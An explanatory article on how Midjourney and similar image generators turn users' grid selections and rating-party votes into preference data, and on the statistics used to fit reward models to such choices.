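# Preference data from user choices in image generation: Midjourney and similar services

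## Background: image generators, grids of outputs and learning from preferences

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Two of the best known are Midjourney, a subscription service run by an independent research lab of the same name, and Stable Diffusion, a model that anyone can download. Such services commonly return several images for one prompt, and the user picks one to enlarge, rework or keep. Each choice records which image the user preferred, at least for the purpose at hand. The service thus collects comparisons without having to commission them, and its developers can use them to train later models to produce the kinds of images people choose. This practice combines diffusion, the method most image generators use to make pictures, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a technique that developed separately and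 that AI laboratories used to turn language models into assistants.

### From noise to image

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes the noise in steps until a picture remains. To build one, engineers take a very large collection of captioned images and add noise to them, a little to some and so much to others that nothing recognizable remains. Then they train a neural network to estimate which part of a noisy image is noise, given the image, its caption and the amount of noise. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes generation as running diffusion, the process of adding noise, in reverse.

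To make a new picture, the program fills the canvas with random numbers, and the network estimates the noise in them based on the user's prompt. The program subtracts part of that estimate and feeds the slightly cleaner result back in, often for tens of rounds. The early rounds settle the coarse layout, such as the horizon and the position of large shapes, and the later ones fill in edges and textures. The prompt affects every round because training linked certain words with certain image contents. Many systems strengthen that effect with classifier-free guidance. In each round, the program makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, then moves further in the direction in which the prompt changed the estimate.

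Even when the prompt and all settings stay fixed, the picture changes from run to run because the random numbers differ. A patch of static that is darker than its surroundings may shift the first estimate towards a roof in that spot, and each later round starts from an image in which the roof is a little more definite. Different static might lead to a tree instead, or put the roof on the left. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over pictures for each prompt, and each run draws a new sample from it.

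Midjourney users have some control over the random noise from which an image is generated. Midjourney's help page *Seeds* compares this noise to the static on a television screen and explains that a user can fix it with a seed, a whole number between 0 and 4,294,967,295. Otherwise, Midjourney uses a new random seed each time. Prompt FAQs, a community guide to Midjourney, adds that all the images in a batch share one seed, even though they differ. Adobe's *Understanding Firefly API Seeds* defines a seed in its own image generator, Firefly, as the starting value for a random number generator. Midjourney's seeds probably work the same way, in which case one seed can produce as many separate fields of noise as the program needs.

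### Several images for one prompt

*Variation and Upscale Functions in Midjourney* (Luo, Ashari and colleagues, 2024), a beginner's guide for landscape architects, uses a prompt for a colourful community garden with people hard at work, a tool shed and a trellis, in the style of a realistic photograph. The prompt is fairly careful but leaves most of the picture open, including the season, the time of day, the height of the camera, the number of people and the side on which the shed stands. Few users could list their preferences about such details in advance, though many would have them on seeing the result. A set of alternatives lets users choose the image they prefer without having to describe it first.

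Quality also varies from one generated image to the next. Wu and colleagues observed that users of generators usually had to cherry-pick results to avoid awkward limbs and faces. In a hypothetical case where half of all images had a serious flaw and flaws occurred independently, a service that showed one image per prompt would show a flawed one half the time, but if it showed four, all of them would be flawed for only one prompt in sixteen.

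This reasoning comes from an outsider, but Midjourney's prices support it. According to a copy of its manual from May 2023, an average job took about one minute on a graphics processor (GPU), and Midjourney sold extra processor time at $4 an hour (Midjourney, 2023). A grid of four images thus cost a subscriber roughly seven cents, or under two cents an image. The basic plan, at $10 a month, included 3.3 hours of fast processing, enough for about 200 grids. Three extra images are cheap compared with the risk of losing a user who has spent several minutes wording a prompt. Some subscribers wanted far more images, and the most expensive plan let them run the same prompt up to 40 times with one command.

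Sampling has since become faster. When Midjourney made version 8.1 its default model, it said standard images took four seconds. The cheaper Draft mode of versions 8.1 and 8.2 produces 24 images per grid, according to a company changelog of October 2026 relayed in Releasebot's *Midjourney Release Notes* (2026). The four images in the standard grid are therefore a convention, not a technical limit. The K images that a service shows together for one prompt are called the choice set, written x1 to xK. In Midjourney's standard grid, K is 4.

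### One user at the grid

Midjourney at first ran mainly through the chat platform Discord, where users typed prompts to a bot, often in public channels. The early manual, which survives in a copy of Midjourney's *MJ Docs*, describes the steps a user followed. In this example, the user wants an image of the community garden.

A new user joins Midjourney's Discord server, opens a channel for newcomers, and sends the command /imagine followed by a description of the image she wants. About a minute later, the bot posts a two-by-two grid of images. In versions 1 to 3 of the model, each image measured only 256 by 256 pixels, which was large enough to judge the composition but too small for most other uses. The grid has two rows of buttons below it. The buttons in the upper row, U1 to U4, upscale the image with that number to roughly 1024 by 1024 pixels, adding detail by default. The buttons in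 the lower row, V1 to V4, produce a new grid of four variations that resemble the chosen image in style and composition.

Say the third image has the trellis in a good place but the gardeners look stiff. She presses V3 and gets a new grid. In its second image the gardeners bend over the beds as they should, so she presses U2 and receives the large version. Below it are buttons for more variations, an even larger image of about 1664 by 1664 pixels, and a repeat of the upscale with less added detail. If she had disliked all four of the first images, she could have rerun the prompt to get another grid.

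By this point she has made two selections, though nobody asked her for an opinion. A selection is the recorded act of picking one image from a choice set. A new user had about 25 free jobs, and upscales and variations drew on the same allowance as prompts, so she had some reason to press a button only for an image she had a use for.

The U buttons originally enlarged an image, which used up a subscriber's fast processor time, according to Midjourney's *Discord Interface*. Version 4 drew its grid images at 512 by 512 pixels, but version 5, in 2023, drew them at 1024 by 1024, so the buttons had nothing left to enlarge. Since then they have separated an image from its grid so that the user can download it more easily or reach further editing tools, according to Midjourney's *Discord Quick Start*. By 2024 a user who wanted a larger picture had to take a second step and choose between a subtle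 and a creative upscaler, which could take up to twice as many GPU minutes as the original grid, according to Midjourney's *Upscalers*. A user who pressed U3 in 2024 may therefore have wanted only a closer look, whereas in 2022 the same press used processor time to produce a finished picture. Anyone who pools such records across versions has to allow for this difference. On the website, which offers more options, a user can open an image and vary it, upscale it, rewrite its prompt, edit parts of it or animate it, according to Midjourney's *Modifying Your Creations*.

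Like Midjourney users, people using Stable Diffusion on its community's Discord server picked from sets of images. Wu and colleagues found that a user there sent a prompt to a bot, received several images, and sent the favourite back with the original prompt to get refined versions. Of the 25,205 prompts they extracted from the chat history, 23,722 had produced exactly four images.

### Learning from comparisons

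The idea of training on such records comes from work outside image generation. A language model that has only had its initial training on a large amount of text can continue a passage plausibly, but a plausible continuation of a question is not always a helpful answer. Nobody can write a formula for helpfulness, but people can usually say which of two answers they find better, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgments to train the model. Wu and colleagues credit InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained this way, with laying the foundation for ChatGPT.

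The procedure has three steps. The developer first collects comparisons by having the model write two or more answers to the same prompt and paying workers to mark the one they prefer or rank them all.

Engineers then train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. They adjust it until the answers people preferred tend to receive higher rewards than the answers people rejected. They usually assume that a larger gap in reward makes the preference more probable, and the standard form of this assumption is the Luce choice rule. Only differences between rewards have meaning, because adding five to every reward would leave the predicted preferences the same.

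In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. People don't need to read these answers, because a reward model trained on a limited number of human judgements can score as many as the available computing power allows.

There is a weakness in this arrangement. The reward model is a fair guide only to outputs like those people compared, and a training process that pushes hard for higher scores will sooner or later reach outputs that score well for bad reasons. If the workers tended to prefer the longer of two answers, for example, training may produce padding. Developers therefore add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. It takes its name from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved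 from another. Write π(x) for the probability that the model in training gives to an output x, and π₀(x) for the probability that a frozen copy of the original model gives to it, both for the same prompt. Training then seeks the π that maximizes

average of [ r(x) − β · log( π(x) / π₀(x) ) ], with x drawn from π

where r(x) is the reward. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, and the KL penalty is β times that, β being a positive number that the developer sets.

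The smaller β is, the more a given difference in reward changes the model. Suppose one output for a prompt has a reward 0.23 higher than another. With β at 0.1, the π that maximizes the expression makes the odds of the first against the second about ten times what they were in the original model. With β at 1, the odds rise by only about a quarter. At either value, RLHF in this form only shifts probability among outputs the original model could already produce, so an output that had zero probability stays at zero, however high its reward.

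The same three steps can be used with images instead of text answers, although the third step needs different training algorithms, since a diffusion model builds its output through many rounds of denoising and the probability of a finished image is hard to compute. Only the first step requires human labour. The developer can pay people to compare pairs of images, or ask users to do it, as Midjourney does in the "rating parties" it holds before a release.

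The woman with the garden prompt had already done something very similar when she chose one of four images for her prompt. In some respects she was better placed than a paid worker, because she knew what she meant by the prompt. But a worker receives instructions about what to judge, and she had none. She wanted a picture of a garden for a purpose the record does not contain, and she might have pressed the same button out of curiosity. If users already pick an image as they work, can the pick replace the paid comparison?

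## What Midjourney and its users record

Midjourney collects both incidental feedback and solicited ratings. Incidental feedback is a signal that people leave while using a product for something else, as when Midjourney users choose among images for their own purposes. A solicited rating is a judgement that people give because a company or researcher asked for it, as when Midjourney asks users to vote on images it supplies before a release. Midjourney has explained publicly how it gathers solicited ratings and what it hopes to learn from them. It has published only a few general phrases about incidental feedback, and the claim that Midjourney uses upscales to train its models rests largely on an outsider's guess.

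### Traces of ordinary use

On Discord, pressing the upscale button is the clearest sign of a choice. In its help text on video, Midjourney tells users to press U1 to U4 to separate their "favorite image" from the grid, so the company also treats the press as picking a favourite. A user who requests variations also singles out one image, but likes it only enough to continue with it, not enough to stop there. Someone who downloads a picture probably means to keep it. Midjourney offers a separate video download for social media, and choosing it suggests what the user wants the video for.

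Users can also press a heart button. On the test version of Midjourney's website, the heart saves a visual style under a "Liked" tab so that the user can find it again, according to Prompt FAQs' *Office Hours Notes* (2026), an unofficial record of Midjourney's question sessions for users. Such a like is partly a bookmark. Midjourney was also testing a feature that would automatically add a heart to the final result of its Style Creator, a tool for making new styles, without the user pressing the button.

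Users also show dissatisfaction when they rerun a prompt, probably because they found none of the four images good enough. According to a changelog that Releasebot relayed, a newer option lets users rerun images from version 8.2 "with thinking", where the software looks for places where the image missed the prompt, such as wrong objects or faulty anatomy, and then generates again. A user who chooses this option probably objects to the image's accuracy, whether or not she finds it beautiful.

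Images on Midjourney are public by default, and users can upscale each other's work, so the person who picks an image is not always the person who wrote the prompt. Under Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026), an image that another user upscales still belongs to its original creator. Anyone who wanted to train on upscales would have to decide whether to give another user's choice as much weight as the prompt writer's.

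### Fan's guess

Jim Fan (2023), an AI researcher at Nvidia, explained in a few sentences why Midjourney would want such records. His argument has four premises:

1. A user who upscales an image prefers it to the alternatives.
2. The company can collect these choices cheaply.
3. The choices match what the company's own users want.
4. More users make better training possible, and better training brings more users.

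He concluded that it would be a "huge waste" not to use upscales as a reward signal. He therefore suggested that Midjourney had been running RLHF on a massive scale, possibly the largest such effort for any text-to-image model. He called this a guess and offered no information from inside the company.

If all four premises are true, Midjourney had a good motive to train on upscales. To conclude that it did, one has to assume that the company uses any data that would be valuable to it. A small company may not have time to do that, and Midjourney had about ten people in the summer of 2022.

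The choices are easy to collect because users make them anyway, but they may be too easy to make. Since version 5, pressing a U button has used none of the user's GPU time, and a press is weaker evidence of preference when the button is easier to press.

Fan's claim about the user base is stronger. Upscales come from the people Midjourney wants to please, whereas a hired worker may never have used an image generator. But a user who runs hundreds of prompts a week makes far more picks than one who runs a few, so a model trained on all the picks, unweighted, would mostly learn the taste of the heaviest users.

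Midjourney has at times acted as though more use means better training. When it released version 6.1 in 2024, it made the new model the default "to maximize data collection and support future development", as The Decoder reported. It also planned to base the improvements in version 6.2 on data from people's use of 6.1. But growth would sustain itself in the way Fan described only if extra picks kept improving the images and people chose a service because of that improvement. Fan gave no evidence for either condition.

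### What Midjourney has confirmed

Midjourney's founder, David Holz, came closest to confirming Fan's guess eight months before Fan made it. In an August 2022 interview with The Verge, *'An engine for the imagination'*, he said that the latest update had made everything look much better. He said the company had "just used the user data based off what people liked making", and had not added a lot of paintings to the training data, as people might think.

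If Holz was right, Midjourney had by then trained on something its users did, though he didn't specify what. People might have shown what they liked making by upscaling an image, marking it as a favourite or rating it on request. The comparison with paintings also suggests a different method from the one Fan had in mind. Paintings would have gone into the training set as examples to imitate, and the liked images may have too, without a reward model.

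Midjourney issued a written statement in January 2026, when California law began to require developers of generative AI to describe their training data. *AB2013 Documentation* (2026) lists "data our users provide through use of the Midjourney service" among the company's sources, along with human "annotations, ratings, and preferences to help reinforce model learning". Either phrase could include upscales, but users also provide prompts and uploaded pictures, and the rating parties alone would account for the ratings and preferences. The word "reinforce" is consistent with RLHF but does not confirm that Midjourney uses it.

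Midjourney's contracts with its users add little. The terms of May 2026 give the company a perpetual licence to reproduce and make derivative works from users' inputs and the images they produce. The terms don't mention training or the use of upscales as feedback, although they list "favorites" among the personal information a user may provide. In Midjourney's *Privacy Policy* (2025), the company reserves the right to use personal data to "improve our Service". In the section for Californians, it reports collecting information on how people interact with the site, as well as inferences that could be used to profile someone's preferences. This wording is broad enough to permit training on upscales, but many companies that train no models use similar wording. The policy dates from June 2025, and ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents, detected a revision in September 2026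 that widened the definition of personal data.

Researchers at Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models looked for disclosures of this kind shortly before the California document appeared. Their *Midjourney Transparency Report*, of December 2025, gave the company zeros for disclosing which usage data it trained on, for telling users about it, and for disclosing the instructions it gives to the people who produce its data. Midjourney had by then, however, issued public instructions for at least one rating party. The scores are therefore better evidence that Midjourney publishes no systematic account of its data than that it has never described any of its practices.

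Midjourney does not confirm in any of these documents that it trains its models on upscales. The notes on its office hours of 14 October 2026 do not mention training data, but that session covered the website and not model updates. Holz told The Verge that he would answer questions by voice for four hours at a time, with about a thousand people listening, so he may well have addressed the matter in a session that nobody wrote down. Given his 2022 remark and the plans for version 6.2, Midjourney has probably trained on incidental feedback in some form. It remains an inference that this feedback included upscales, and that Midjourney trained a reward model on them, as Fan supposed.

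Google (2026) is more direct about Flow, its tool for generating images and video. In a privacy notice that took effect in May 2026, Google tells users that it collects their interactions, their generated output, which features they use, and their feedback, and that it uses this data to develop "machine learning technologies", among other things. Like Midjourney, Google does not specify whether choosing one image over another counts as a preference in training.

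### The rating parties

Midjourney has been much more open about its rating parties. It held one for version 5 in March 2023, when Buntworthy (2023), a user, posted some favourite pictures from the party's Discord channel and urged other subscribers to rate. For version 6, Holz invited all paying members to a ranking page, and the technology site Geeky Gadgets reproduced his announcement. Midjourney has since held several rounds of parties for versions 7 and 8.

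Midjourney's directions to raters have hardly changed since version 6. Raters see two images at a time, made from random prompts by other community members, and choose the one they personally find more beautiful. On a computer, they can press 1 for the left image, 2 for the right, or 3 to skip if they are unsure. Midjourney asks them to take the task seriously and provide good data.

Unlike an upscale, each vote thus links two particular images to a stated question. The skip key also keeps some noise out of the data, because a rater who saw no difference would otherwise press a key more or less at random. Midjourney has not published what it does with the skips. If it throws them away, it loses some information, since a skip suggests the two images are about equally good.

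Because the question is about beauty, the votes cannot teach a model everything. Holz admitted this in the version 6 announcement, where he wrote that most of the improvements were in areas such as prompt understanding, world knowledge and text rendering, which raters would hardly notice in the images they were shown.

#### Bad images first

Version 7 had three rounds of rating and version 8 had four. For the first version 7 round, Midjourney warned raters in *V7 Rating Party!* that the images were plain, boring, "unopinionated" or bad so that its system could learn what new things the community wanted. It told them not to worry about the quality, because images at the first party were always embarrassing and labelling "junk" was a very important part of the process. Midjourney gave version 8 raters nearly the same warning in *V8 Rating Party!*.

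Midjourney has not explained why plain images are good for this purpose, but a likely reason is that two of them can differ in little more than one feature. If two plain pictures of a community garden differ mainly in that one has warm evening light and the other a grey sky, a vote between them is mostly a vote on the light. A finished model might give every garden evening light, and then no pair of its images would test whether people want that. Outright failures are useful because a reward model can learn to score them lower from pairs in which people rejected them. For example, a model in training will sometimes produce gardeners with three arms.

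Midjourney followed its round of bad images with a round of good ones. It explained in *V7 Rating Party* that the earlier round had been more about learning what is bad, and that the second would be about learning what is good. It made the same change in the third round for version 8, described in *V8 Rating Party*. This order makes sense if Midjourney trains a reward model. Votes against images with obvious errors, such as a person with three arms, are of little help in choosing between two good images, and an improved model will mostly produce good images.

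#### Lettering, taste and resolution

Between those two rounds for version 8, Midjourney spent a day on prompts that ask for text in the image. *V8 Rating Party! (Round 2)* gives the purpose as seeing whether Midjourney could tune the model's typography before release. Raters still had to select the more beautiful image. If a lovely poster for a community garden misspells "community" and a dull one spells it correctly, a rater who follows the directions should choose the lovely one, and her vote would then count in favour of the misspelling. Midjourney may have expected most people to find garbled lettering ugly, or it may have chosen pairs that differed in little else, but it has not explained its reasoning.

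The last rating round for each version had a different aim from the earlier ones. Midjourney announced the third round for version 7 in *V7 Rating Party*, promising pairs of images in very different styles to help it calibrate personalization, the feature that adapts images to one user's taste. It described the final round for version 8 in much the same way in *V8 Rating Party*, and kept that round open until the release. If half the raters choose a pastel watercolour and half choose a dark photograph, their choices help tell the two groups apart but are almost useless for deciding how the model should draw by default.

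Midjourney also asked version 7 raters to fill in a demographic survey, which it said helped it balance its default style across all the types of people in its community. Rating party participants are volunteers and may differ from people who don't attend. Midjourney could use the survey to give more weight to votes from groups that seldom take part, but it has not described how it does the balancing.

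While preparing changes for versions 8.1 and 8.2, Midjourney later asked people to rank "raw" images at full 2K resolution (about two thousand pixels wide) so that it could tune the model to look good at that size from the start. The company noted in *High-res rating* that it had never held a party at that resolution. Details such as the grain of a wooden fence can vanish when an image shrinks to fit a screen, and votes on small images can't reward a model for getting them right. Ordinary use may also have supplied few choices among large images, since the company reported in *V8.1 Updates* that it was making standard resolution the default for a time to save computing power. It added in the same post that the ratings were continuing to help it improve the quality of version 8.2.

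Midjourney has confirmed that it uses these ratings to change its models. It has not published how many votes it collects, how it chooses the pairs, or what training method it uses to improve its models with the votes.

### Why a company with upscales still asks for pairs

If Fan was right, Midjourney had already recorded an enormous number of user choices when it held these parties. It has not explained why it wanted more, so the reasons below are inferences from the parties' design.

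The simplest reason to ask for ratings is timing. Before version 8 came out, the public had no grids from it and so could not upscale its images. Midjourney could have trained the new model on upscales from version 7, but those would only have shown which of version 7's images people liked. By asking for ratings, the company can get judgements on a new model's output while there is still time to act on them.

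On a ranking page, the company can also choose which images users compare. It can pair images from two candidate models, or two styles that would never appear in the same grid. A user's choice within a standard grid doesn't help the company decide between models, because all four images come from one prompt and one model, usually with the same settings. The company can also show the same pair to a hundred people and learn whether they split evenly or nearly all agree, whereas usually only the person who requested a grid judges it.

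Rating parties also let Midjourney show people images that no customer would otherwise see. Subscribers pay for attractive pictures and would soon complain if the service filled their grids with dull or broken ones to gather training data. Participants in a rating party have agreed to look at such images, and Midjourney has warned them about the quality.

The company gains this control but loses the prompt author's knowledge of what the image needed. A rater comparing two images of a garden can't tell that the person who requested them needed the tool shed on the left so it wouldn't cover the trellis.

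## How one selection becomes preference labels

A vote at a rating party already has the form needed to train a reward model: a prompt, two images and a winner. A selection from a grid has to be converted first, because the user picked the best of four images without ranking the other three. Midjourney has not said publicly whether or how it does this. Psychologists, statisticians and economists developed methods for this kind of conversion long ago, to study how people choose among candidates, jobs and ways of getting to work.

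### Three orderings out of six

Suppose the woman with the garden prompt upscales only x1. A preference label is a training record that one image beat another for a given prompt, so her choice yields three labels: x1 over x2, x1 over x3 and x1 over x4. Four images make six pairs, and her choice gives no label for the three pairs that don't include x1. She may have hesitated between x1 and x2 and rejected x4 at once because a gardener had three arms, but the labels would be the same if she had hesitated over x4 and rejected x2 at once.

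Statisticians call this extraction of pairs rank-breaking. *From PAC to Instance-Optimal Sample Complexity in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2019) gives m(2k − m − 1)/2 as the number of pairs obtained when someone ranks the best m of k items. With four items, a single pick yields three pairs and a full ranking yields all six.

Another way to compare formats is to count the answers a user could have given. A record of one answer out of N equally likely ones carries log₂ N bits of information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when yes and no are equally likely.

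| What the user does | Possible answers | Most information | Pairs settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of two images | 2 | 1 bit | 1 of 1 |
| Picks the best of four | 4 | 2 bits | 3 of 6 |
| Picks the best and the worst of four | 12 | about 3.6 bits | 5 of 6 |
| Ranks all four | 24 | about 4.6 bits | 6 of 6 |

Picking the worst image as well as the best takes one more button press and nearly doubles the information. A full ranking adds only one more bit, the order of the middle two images. The Discord grid had no button for picking the worst image.

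These bit counts are upper limits. A vote between a good picture of a garden and a grey smear carries almost no information because anyone could predict the result, and the same is true of a choice from a grid with one obvious winner. Bit counts also don't measure effort, since a user has to look at twice as many images to pick from four as to pick from two.

### The Luce choice rule

To train a reward model on picks, engineers need a formula that connects rewards with the chance of each pick. The usual one is the Luce choice rule:

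P(user picks xi) = exp(r(xi)) / [ exp(r(x1)) + exp(r(x2)) + … + exp(r(xK)) ]

Each image gets a positive weight, exp(r), where r is its reward, and its chance of being chosen is its share of the total weight. Adding the same number to every reward multiplies all the weights by the same factor, so the shares do not change.

R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, derived the rule in 1959 from a single axiom, independence of irrelevant alternatives. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) gives a rough version of the axiom, in which the odds between two alternatives stay the same when more alternatives become available. Under this axiom, if users pick x1 twice as often as x3 from one grid, they must do so from every grid that contains both.

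With only two images, Luce's rule reduces to the model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in which the chance that x1 beats x2 is 1 / (1 + exp(r(x2) − r(x1))). Robin Plackett extended the idea to rankings in 1975. In his model, the user picks the best image by Luce's rule, then the best of those left, and so on. *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* (2023) treats both models as consequences of Luce's axiom and lists the training of ChatGPT as one use of such methods. According to *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule*, every logistic regression on choices among discrete options assumes Luce's rule, which neuroscientists call the softmax function.

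In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues applied the rule to Midjourney's grid, treating the upscaled image as the user's pick, to prove a theorem about models retrained on such picks. They assumed that users choose this way and did not test the assumption on Midjourney's records.

Suppose the four garden images have rewards of 1, 0.5, 0 and −0.5. Their weights are about 2.72, 1.65, 1 and 0.61, which add up to 5.97. Users therefore pick them with probabilities of about 0.46, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.10, so they pick the best image less than half the time. A pick from this grid carries 1.8 bits on average, slightly below the maximum of two. Under Plackett's model, a user asked to rank all four would put them in the order of their rewards about one time in seven.

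A user may sometimes pick an image with a lower reward because her liking for each image at that moment is its reward plus a random disturbance, and she picks the image with the highest total. McFadden showed in 1973 that, if the disturbances are independent and identically distributed, this produces the Luce rule if and only if they follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the high side. He also pointed out that the same mathematics describes one person whose tastes fluctuate and a population of people whose tastes are fixed but different. A 62 per cent vote for x1 over x2 may therefore come from mild individual preferences or from two groups with firm, opposing preferences, and we can't tell which from pooled votes alone.

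Fitting works backwards, from picks to rewards. For each grid, write xw for the image the user picked. The log-likelihood of all the picks is

sum over grids of [ r(xw) − log( exp(r(x1)) + … + exp(r(xK)) ) ]

and training adjusts the reward model to make this sum as large as possible. If the garden user picks x1 while the model holds the rewards above, her grid contributes log 0.46, or about −0.79. The adjustment raises x1's reward with a force of 0.54, which is one minus the probability the model gave to the pick, and lowers the other three with forces of 0.28, 0.17 and 0.10. A pick that the model already thought nearly certain barely changes it.

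In older applications of the Bradley–Terry model, the same items are compared many times. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) gives procedures for finding each competitor's best-fitting score from a record of contests, and a chess player may have hundreds of games. A generated image usually appears in only one grid, shown to one user. If each image were given its own separately fitted score, the best fit would push every winner's score towards infinity. A reward model avoids this by computing the score from the image and the prompt, so what it learns from one picture of a garden can apply to others, though it needs labels from many grids to learn anything useful.

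### One choice or three pairs

An engineer can fit a model to the four-way choice directly. Wu and colleagues did roughly this with the Stable Diffusion records. They kept each prompt and its two, three or four images together as one training example, and trained their model to match the prompt more closely to the preferred image than to the others. An engineer can also split the choice into three pairs, each containing the chosen image and one of the others, and fit the Bradley–Terry model to each pair as if it were a separate vote. This is convenient for anyone who also has votes on real pairs, such as those from rating parties, or whose training software accepts only pairs.

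The two methods give different numbers for the same event. In the example, x1's chance of winning a pairwise comparison is 0.62 against x2, 0.73 against x3, and 0.82 against x4. The product of these chances is 0.37, but the chance that a user picks x1 from the grid is 0.46. The product would be right if three strangers each judged one pair. But a user choosing from the grid makes a single decision, and if she prefers x1 to x2, she will probably prefer it to x3 as well.

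Under the Luce rule, splitting each selection into pairs does not distort the rewards. Suppose 1,000 users see the example grid. About 455 of them pick x1, 276 pick x2, 167 pick x3 and 102 pick x4. A user who picks x3 supplies the pairs x3 over x1 and x3 over x2, but no comparison of x1 with x2. The records that compare x1 with x2 come only from the 731 users who picked one or the other. In those records, x1 wins 455 times out of 731, or 62 per cent, which is the share the Bradley–Terry model predicts for a reward gap of 0.5. The other two images reduce the picks of x1 and x2 by the same proportion, so they don't change the ratio between them. The same argument works for every pair, and *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) attributes it to the independence axiom.

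The split overstates the amount of evidence. Three pairs look like three decisions, worth up to three bits, but the user made one decision worth at most two. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett--Luce model* (2023) makes the same point about rankings, where treating the pairs as Bradley–Terry data means ignoring the dependence between pairs from the same ranking. If the four images are equally good, the standard formula gives the margin of error for twice as many picks, which is about 30 per cent too narrow.

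Counting the pairs from one selection as separate votes distorts the rewards as well as their error bars, and the distortion grows with the size of the grid. One pick from a 24-image Draft grid splits into 23 pairs. Early in training, when the model gives every image the same reward, those pairs push the winner's reward up 23 times as hard as a single vote at a rating party does. A model trained on an unadjusted mixture would mostly learn from people making drafts. Multiplying the weight of each pair by 2/K, where K is the number of images in the grid, removes the excess, at least while the rewards are close together.

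*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) tests whether two groups have different preferences by breaking each ranking into pairs that share no item, so that the comparisons are independent. A full ranking of four images gives two such pairs. Picking one image from four gives three pairs, but all of them include the winner, so only one can be kept. If the images are equally good, this method needs 50% more picks to match the precision of fitting a model to the whole four-way choice. Fitting the whole choice also avoids counting the three overlapping pairs as independent evidence, so the main reason to split it is convenience.

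### Near-duplicates in the grid

All of this depends on Luce's axiom, which fails in a well-known kind of choice. The economist Gérard Debreu gave an example in 1960, a choice between a Debussy quartet and a Beethoven symphony. Adding a second recording of the symphony under another conductor should not win many people over from Debussy, yet the Luce rule implies that it does. McFadden uses a pony and a bicycle. Suppose people are evenly divided between them, and a second bicycle is added that differs only in colour. We would expect half the people to still choose the pony and a quarter to choose each bicycle, but the rule predicts a third for each option. Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* has the version best known to students of transport, in which painting some of the buses a different colour reduces the car's predicted share from a half to a third.

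Image grids can have the same problem because the four images come from one model and one prompt, so several may share a composition. Suppose x1 shows the community garden from above (scene A), x2, x3 and x4 are nearly identical views from the gate (scene B), and the user has no preference between the scenes. If she first chooses a scene and then picks any image that shows it, she picks x1 half the time and each of the other three a sixth of the time.

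An engineer who fits the Luce rule to many such picks finds that users choose x1 three times as often as x2 and concludes that x1's reward is higher by ln 3, or about 1.1, when the true difference is zero. The fitted model would predict that 75 per cent of users prefer A when they see one image of each scene, but they would split evenly. Converting the picks into pairwise comparisons does not help, because x1 still beats each copy three times for every time it loses to that copy.

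The error becomes serious if the reward is then used to train the generator. With the KL penalty described earlier and β at 1, a spurious gap of ln 3 triples the odds of generating scene A rather than scene B. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 59,000. In a grid with three copies of one scene, the fourth image usually shows something the generator draws less often, so the bias would lead the reward model to score images higher for being unusual.

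This assumes that the user chooses the scene first. If she cares mostly about hands and faces, three views from the gate give her three chances of a well-drawn gardener, and she may well pick one of them more than half the time. Users probably choose in both ways. A service could test this by showing some people a grid with three near-copies and others a grid with one, and checking whether the odd image is picked at a different rate.

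In McFadden's example, people choosing among a pony and two similar bicycles pick the pony more often than the first bicycle, but they pick the two equally often when the second bicycle is removed. No formula that converts a separate score for each option into choice probabilities can reproduce this pattern, because the scores contain no information about which options resemble each other. An ordinary reward model scores each image independently of the rest of the grid, so any correction for similar images has to come from outside the model.

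Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the independence property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations" and proposed a model in which a person's likings for similar options can rise and fall together. Such models were expensive to compute at the time. McFadden considered the general version impractical for more than four alternatives, which would just have covered Midjourney's grid. Nested logit, the remedy in Bierlaire's lectures, is simpler. It puts similar options into a group, or nest, and has a setting for how alike they are. If all four garden images have the same reward, the chance of picking x1 is

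1 / (1 + 3^μ)

where μ lies between 0 and 1. At μ = 1 the copies count as fully separate images, and x1 gets the quarter that the Luce rule gives it. As μ approaches 0, they count as one image, and x1 gets a half. For an image service, the hard part would be deciding which pictures belong in the same nest. It might be easier to measure the similarity of the images automatically and leave out grids where some are close copies and others are not. A grid of four variations on one image, made with the V buttons, should do less harm, since all four resemble each other to about the same degree. Pairs avoid the trouble altogether, as a set of two cannot contain one image and several copies of another.

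### Ties, skips and second picks

The grid has no button for a tie, so a user who likes two images equally but wants only one upscale has to pick between them. If she picks at random, this adds noise but no bias, because equally liked images win equally often over many grids. Recording ties would still reduce the amount of data needed, since one answer of "about the same" can replace many contradictory picks.

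In *Pick-a-Pic*, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) tried three formats for a web application that collects preferences: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with ties. They found that the last did best on both user engagement and agreement between raters. Chance may partly explain why raters agreed more on pairs than on four images, since two people choosing at random agree half the time on a pair without ties and only a quarter of the time on a grid of four. However, chance can't explain why the tie option increased agreement, because a third answer makes accidental agreement less likely.

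To train on ties, Kirstain and colleagues gave each image half a win. Training then pulls the two rewards together, with more force the further apart they are. Another treatment, which Csiszár (2010), in *EM algorithms for permutation models*, credits to Rao and Kupper, makes a tie an outcome with its own probability. In terms of rewards, the chance that x1 beats x2 becomes

exp(r(x1)) / [ exp(r(x1)) + θ · exp(r(x2)) ]

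where θ is a number greater than 1, and whatever probability the two possible wins leave over goes to the tie. With θ at 1.5, two equally good images tie 20 per cent of the time. A reward gap of 1 reduces that to 16 per cent, and a gap of 3 to 4 per cent.

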